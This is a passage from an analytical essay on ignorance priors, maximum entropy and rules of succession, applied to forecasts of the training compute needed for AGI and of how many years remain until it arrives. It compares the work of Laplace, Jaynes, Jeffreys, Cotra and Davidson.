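If m = 1/x and the mean and variance of log x are known, maximizing entropy gives a lognormal distribution, meaning that the exponent follows a bell curve. The exponential and lognormal distributions can give very different probabilities. An exponential with a mean of 10^31 FLOP assigns a 1% probability to a requirement below 10^29 FLOP and about 1 in 22,000 to one above 10^32 FLOP. A lognormal whose exponent has a mean of 31 and a standard deviation of 2 assigns 16% and 31% to the same ranges.

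The constraints account for much of this difference. A forecaster who knew the mean and variance of log x would get the same lognormal from a uniform m, because those constraints can absorb the factor 1/x. To see the effect of the base measure alone, suppose two forecasters both know that the requirement exceeds 10^27 FLOP and has a mean of 10^31. The one who uses a uniform m assigns a probability of 1% to a requirement below 10^29, and the one who uses 1/x assigns 42%.

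Maximum entropy can also fix the exponent k of a power law, given the average of log(x/M). If the requirement is on average 0.43 orders of magnitude above today's largest run, k = 1, and if it is on average 4.3 orders above, k = 0.1. But then someone has to choose the average instead of k, and nobody has measured either one.

### Whether a probability can express ignorance

Norton's main objection is more fundamental than the change of unit. He accepts only redescriptions that undo themselves when repeated, because then neither description has a feature that the other lacks. He shows that even these can impose requirements that no probability distribution meets.

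His argument applies to a requirement known only to lie between 10^27 and 10^35 FLOP. One such redescription reverses the exponents, so that 27 changes places with 35. If this leaves the prior unchanged, half of the probability lies below 10^31. Another reverses the FLOP figures, and if this also leaves the prior unchanged, half of the probability lies below about 5 × 10^34. Both can hold only if there is no probability between 10^31 and about 5 × 10^34. The same reasoning from other starting points removes the probability everywhere else. A log-uniform prior is unchanged by the first reversal, and a uniform prior is unchanged by the second.

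Norton concludes that complete ignorance is a real state of belief that no probability distribution can represent. A person in that state gives the same degree of belief to every claim that is neither certain nor impossible, including "below 10^29", "from 10^29 to 10^31" and "below 10^31". Probabilities can't do this, because the third must equal the sum of the first two, and all three can be equal only if they are zero.

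Jaynes argued in 1968 that rejecting complete ignorance because it does not exist would be like rejecting Euclidean geometry because physical points do not exist. He compared the role of complete ignorance in inference to that of zero in arithmetic. On this view, a prior such as 1/x is an idealisation that helps in constructing realistic priors, and its infinite total is unsurprising.

This answers people who dismiss the idea as unreal, but Norton's objection is that it has the wrong mathematical form. The comparison with a point is also weak, because shrinking an already small dot hardly changes the result, while widening the range of a log-uniform prior keeps changing it. The probability of the first tenfold step falls from 25% to 12.5% to 7%, and is zero in the limit. Norton acknowledges that his own alternative, a state of ignorance, resists Bayesian updating, so a forecaster who adopted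 it could not use an unsuccessful run of 10^28 FLOP to revise a probability.

In his chapter *Ignorance priors and transformation groups* (2003), Jaynes calls the task of turning prior information into a unique prior the "as yet unfinished half of probability theory".

### How forecasters have chosen distributions

The best-known distribution over AI training compute came from Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In her 2020 draft report on "biological anchors", she estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with the algorithms of the time. Her lowest anchor was the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood, about 10^24 FLOP. Her highest was the computation performed by all nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10^41 FLOP. The anchors in between were estimates for training neural networks comparable to the brain. Cotra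 spread each anchor over several orders of magnitude and combined the resulting distributions with weights she chose by judgment, including 5% for the lifetime anchor and 10% for evolution.

Her method uses the same logarithmic scale as the 1/x prior but gives the tenfold ranges unequal probabilities, for reasons drawn from biology. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against those reasons. He held that brains and machines use computation so differently that a figure for one is little help in estimating the other, and that the amount required depends on what the designers know. If he is right, the anchors provide no usable constraint, and invariance can't replace them because it doesn't determine where most of the probability belongs.

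Later models handle the threshold in different ways. GATE, a 2025 economic model of AI automation, takes the compute needed for full automation as an input that users can change. The timelines forecast published with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario, relies mainly on the length of the tasks that AI can complete. It uses lognormal distributions for many of its inputs, fitted to ranges that the forecasters chose. Maximum entropy also gives a lognormal distribution when the mean and variance of log x are known, but here they come from the forecasters' judgment.

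In February 2026 the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, quoted in the wiki entry *AlexNet*, compared Cotra's earlier guesses with newer estimates of how quickly spending on AI grows and the price of compute falls. Such comparisons can show whether a forecaster misjudged the supply of compute, but not how much compute AGI needs.

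## Ignorance priors for the time until AGI

A forecaster who can't say how much compute AGI needs can instead estimate directly when it will arrive. In the simplest model, every year of research has the same unknown probability p of producing AGI. The continuous version replaces p with an unknown rate λ, the average number of arrivals per year, and the probability of no AGI in T years is e^(−λT). The only evidence is that AGI has not arrived yet, so the forecast depends heavily on the prior for p or λ.

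### Laplace, Jaynes and Jeffreys

Laplace gave every value of p between 0 and 1 the same density. After S successes in n trials, the next trial then succeeds with probability (S + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. The rule is equivalent to adding one imagined success, called a *virtual success*, and one imagined failure to the real data. The number of virtual successes represents the strength of the prior. People usually date AI research from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. That makes 70 failed years by 2026, so the rule gives a probability of 1/72, or 1.4%, for AGI in the following year.

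Someone still has to choose the length of a trial, which brings back partition dependence. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a probability of 1/3 for an earthquake in the next decade. The other uses ten one-year trials and gets 10/21, or about 48%. They disagree because a uniform prior on the chance per decade is not uniform on the chance per year.

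Jaynes also objected that Laplace's prior learns too slowly in some cases. If one sample of an unlabelled compound dissolves in water, a chemist concludes that all of it is soluble, but Laplace's rule gives the next sample only a 2/3 chance of dissolving. To derive a replacement, Jaynes imagined a crowd of people with every sort of opinion about the probability p. New evidence multiplies everyone's odds, p/(1 − p), by the same factor. He argued that if the crowd as a whole is completely ignorant, the distribution of opinions should be the same afterwards. Only a density proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)) has this property for every factor. This is the 1/x prior applied to odds, and many people call it the Haldane prior after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. For a rate λ, Jaynes imagined two observers whose watches run at different speeds, and arrived at 1/λ.

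Jeffreys's general rule uses the *Fisher information*, which is the average squared slope of the log-likelihood and measures how sharply an experiment's data would discriminate between nearby values of a parameter. The Jeffreys prior is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information. Changing the parameter rescales that square root by the same factor as a probability density, so the rule, unlike plain indifference, gives equivalent priors whichever parameter one starts from. For a fixed number of trials, the Jeffreys prior is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), midway between the other two. For events counted over a fixed time T, the Fisher information is T/λ, so the prior is proportional to 1/√λ.

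### Seventy years without AGI

All three approaches lead to a prior on the rate of the form λ^(k−1), where k is 1 for a flat prior, 1/2 for Jeffreys and 0 for Jaynes. Multiplying by the likelihood e^(−λT) gives the posterior, and averaging over it gives the probability of AGI within the next t years:

1 − (1 + t/T)^(−k).

With T = 70, the results are as follows.

| Prior on the rate | k | AGI within 10 years | AGI by 2100 |
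|---|---|---|---|
| 1/λ | 0 (as a limit) | 0% | 0% |
| 1/√λ | 1/2 | 6.5% | 30% |
| flat | 1 | 12.5% | 51% |

The formula contains only the ratio t/T, so a forecaster who counts in months gets the same answers as one who counts in years. As with powers of x for compute, this holds for every k, so independence from units doesn't determine whether the answer is 0%, 6.5% or 12.5%. Jaynes's stricter condition gives k = 0, but that is the only value that gives no usable forecast.

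Jaynes himself pointed out the difficulty that, if there have been no successes, the posterior for p still integrates to infinity and is overwhelmingly concentrated at p = 0. He thought this was right for the chemist, who does generalise from a single sample. But it would also mean that one failed year, such as 1957, was enough to conclude that AGI is impossible.

Jaynes held that Laplace's prior is appropriate for someone who already knows that both success and failure are physically possible. His own prior describes an earlier state in which even that is uncertain, and updating it on one success and one failure gives Laplace's prior. Since human brains show that general intelligence is possible, Laplace's prior seems appropriate for AGI.

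I don't think this follows, and the reason is mathematical.

Knowing that AGI is possible rules out only λ = 0, which the 1/λ prior already excludes. The infinite total comes from tiny positive rates, such as one arrival in a billion years, and physical possibility is no evidence against them. If a forecaster keeps 1/λ but excludes rates below some floor, the ten-year probability is 5.8% with a floor of one arrival per thousand years, 3.0% with one per ten thousand, and 1.5% with one per million. Symmetry does not determine the floor, just as it does not determine the upper end of the range for compute.

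In 1932, Haldane proposed a remedy for Laplace's rule that differs from the prior named after him. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) explains that he assigned a prior probability, such as 1/2, to the hypothesis that every trial turns out the same way, and applied Laplace's uniform prior to the rest. If each year is a trial, 70 years without AGI raise the probability that it never arrives from 1/2 to 71/72, and the probability of AGI within the next ten years is about 0.2%.

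Another weakness of Jeffreys's rule is that the prior depends on the design of the experiment. The prior 1/√λ assumes a plan to watch for a fixed time and count every arrival. If the plan is to watch until the first arrival, the data consist of a waiting time w, and the log-likelihood is log λ − λw. The Fisher information is then 1/λ², so Jeffreys's rule gives 1/λ, which leads to the same infinite total. A third plan, to watch for at most 70 years but stop if AGI arrives, gives a ten-year probability of about 5.5%. The record and its likelihood are the same in all three cases. Nobody designed the history of AI research as any of these experiments, so it is hard to see why any one of them would be the right choice.

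### Adding a virtual success

Sevilla and Erdil start from the prior 1/λ, where λ is the yearly rate of events. If S events have occurred in T years, this prior gives a probability of (1 + t/T)^(−S) that none will occur in the next t years. With S = 0 that probability is 1 for any t, which they call absurd, so they add one virtual success. After 70 years without AGI, the probability that it arrives within the next 10 is then 12.5%. They offer two arguments for adding the virtual success.

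The first divides the observation period into N trials, applies Laplace's rule and lets N go to infinity. This removes the arbitrary trial length but keeps Laplace's choice of prior. The same procedure with the Jeffreys prior on p gives 6.5% instead. The limit also starts from an odd prior, since the prior probability of success within any fixed period approaches 1 as the trials get shorter.

Their second argument is a simplified form of Solomonoff induction, which favours hypotheses that short computer programs can express. They consider only programs that print m zeros and then ones for ever, and give each a weight of about 1/m². After N zeros, the probability of at least fN more is 1/(1 + f), which matches the first argument. But the weight 1/m² depends on how m is written in bits. A code that uses fewer bits for large numbers gives weights of about 1/(m (log m)²), and the probability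 of fN more zeros then approaches 1 as N grows, much as it does under 1/λ. The argument also assumes that a one will eventually appear. Sevilla and Erdil note that without this assumption, the program that prints only zeros gains weight as the zeros accumulate.

They acknowledge that the extra success makes low rates improbable by construction. The rule is therefore a poor guide when there is reason to expect a long wait, and they advise against using it when the record is much shorter than the forecast period. The choice of rule matters little when there is plenty of data, but AGI has no such record. For large earthquakes in Chile, using a record that goes back to 1906, their method gives a 55.6% chance of another before 2030, and Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives 60.5%.

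### Davidson's use of other technologies

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson rejected uninformative priors because they make AGI too likely in the early years of the field. Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. With monthly trials, the ten-year chance rises to 99%. The Jeffreys prior with yearly trials still gives 82% over ten years. After updating on the failures up to 2020, Laplace's rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, which Davidson thought was too high because the prior was so optimistic to begin with.

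His alternative has the forecaster choose the probability 1/N that the first trial succeeds, and the number v of virtual successes. After n failures, the next trial succeeds with probability

1/(N + n/v).

He chose v by asking which updates look reasonable. If the first trial has a 1/100 chance of success, then 50 failures reduce the chance for the next trial to 1/150 when v = 1, 1/600 when v = 0.1, and 1/105 when v = 10. He found the change far too large when v = 0.1 and far too small when v = 10, and preferred values between 0.5 and 1.

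He chose N using reference classes, which are groups of comparable past cases. He listed 11 ambitious technologies that scientific fields had set out to build and eventually built, with a median time of 75 years. Allowing for the failures that such a list omits, he put the chance of AGI within 100 years of effort at 25%, which corresponds to a first-year probability of about 1/300. Mathematicians have resolved notable conjectures at a rate of about 1 in 170 per year, which suggested a higher figure, but he considered this class the least relevant. He settled on 1/300, within a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, and called all the arguments fairly weak. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), the choice of reference classes makes a very large difference to the conclusions.

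In the 70-year example, v corresponds to k, and a first-year probability of 1/300 adds 299 imagined years of failure to the 70 real ones. With v = 1, the probability of AGI within ten years falls from 12.5% to 10/379, or 2.6%. The 1/300 figure comes from judgments about other technologies and could not have been derived from invariance under a change of units.

The result also depends on the chosen starting date. Davidson mostly used 1956 but also considered 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable, and 1650, when philosophers began to represent rational thought with symbols. For the flat prior on λ, starting in 2000 instead of 1956 raises the ten-year probability from 12.5% to 28%, and starting in 1650 lowers it to 2.6%.

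Davidson concluded that he trusted priors based on symmetry or entropy less than before. His criticism is fair when Laplace's prior is used alone, but Jaynes regarded an ignorance prior as only the first step, with maximum entropy then used to add whatever else is known. If the average rate λ is 1/300 per year and the base measure is flat, maximum entropy gives an exponential distribution for λ, which is the continuous version of Davidson's prior with v = 1. With Jaynes's own base measure, 1/λ, the same constraint has no solution, because entropy keeps rising as more probability moves towards λ = 0. So even a forecaster who accepts Davidson's figure has to choose the base measure.

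### Counting in years or in compute

Besides using calendar years as trials, Davidson defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have done, and as a 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run. His central estimates for AGI by 2036 were 4% with calendar years, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with compute. The last two were higher because researchers and compute were growing fast. He combined the three, with some weight on AGI being impossible, and arrived at 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

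His cautious assumption was that the largest training run by 2036 would cost $100 million, which on his price forecasts would buy about 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. GPT-6 Astra's training run is estimated at nearly 10^27 FLOP, which already exceeds that, so the trials he expected over 16 years took about six years.

The choice between years and compute also creates a conflict between two invariance arguments. Suppose the largest run grows exponentially, so that s years from now it uses C₀e^(gs) FLOP, and AGI arrives when this reaches the requirement x. If x has a log-uniform prior, the density for the arrival time is proportional to

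(1/x) · dx/ds = g,

which is constant. Every year is equally probable until compute reaches the top of the range. But someone who applies the same argument about units to the waiting time s gets a density proportional to 1/s. Converted back to compute, this is proportional to 1/(x log(x/C₀)), which is not log-uniform.

The conflict arises because multiplying the compute requirement by a constant adds a fixed number of years to the waiting time s, rather than multiplying s by a constant. A density that is unchanged by every such delay must be flat, while one that meets Jaynes's condition for every rescaling of s must be proportional to 1/s. A forecaster can satisfy only one of these conditions, and being ignorant of both quantities is no reason to prefer either.

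The practical difference is large. If AGI requires between 10^27 and 10^35 FLOP and the largest run keeps growing fivefold a year, the log-uniform prior gives AGI an 87% chance within ten years. Raising the upper end to 10^41 lowers this to 50%, and if compute grows only tenfold every five years, the two figures fall to 25% and 14%. Under a log-uniform prior with an upper end, each tenfold increase in compute that fails to produce AGI raises the chance that the next will succeed, while under a prior on λ, each year without AGI lowers the chance for the next year. Davidson also ran a log-uniform model and considered it the better choice for someone confident that AGI will come before compute reaches some upper limit.

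### Median dates and missing evidence

The priors on λ differ most on whether AGI will arrive by 2100, and agree much better on when it would arrive if it does. Counting from 1956, and assuming AGI arrives by 2100, the median date is 2050 under the flat prior, 2053 under the Jeffreys prior and 2056 in the limit of Jaynes's prior.

All three priors take no account of what current systems can do, how quickly they are improving and which obstacles remain. The flat prior would give the same 12.5% for the next ten years if the AI systems of 2026 could only play chess. It also gives AGI a higher probability of arriving in the coming year than in any later one, and lowers the yearly chance after every year without AGI, however much progress was made that year.

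Davidson left such evidence out because he wanted a starting point that forecasters could update. In 2021 he thought the state of AI might rule out AGI for the next five years, and when he assumed no AGI by 2025, his estimate for 2036 fell from 8.0% to 4.6%. Updating on the systems of 2026 requires judging how probable such systems would be if AGI were five years away, and how probable if it were fifty.
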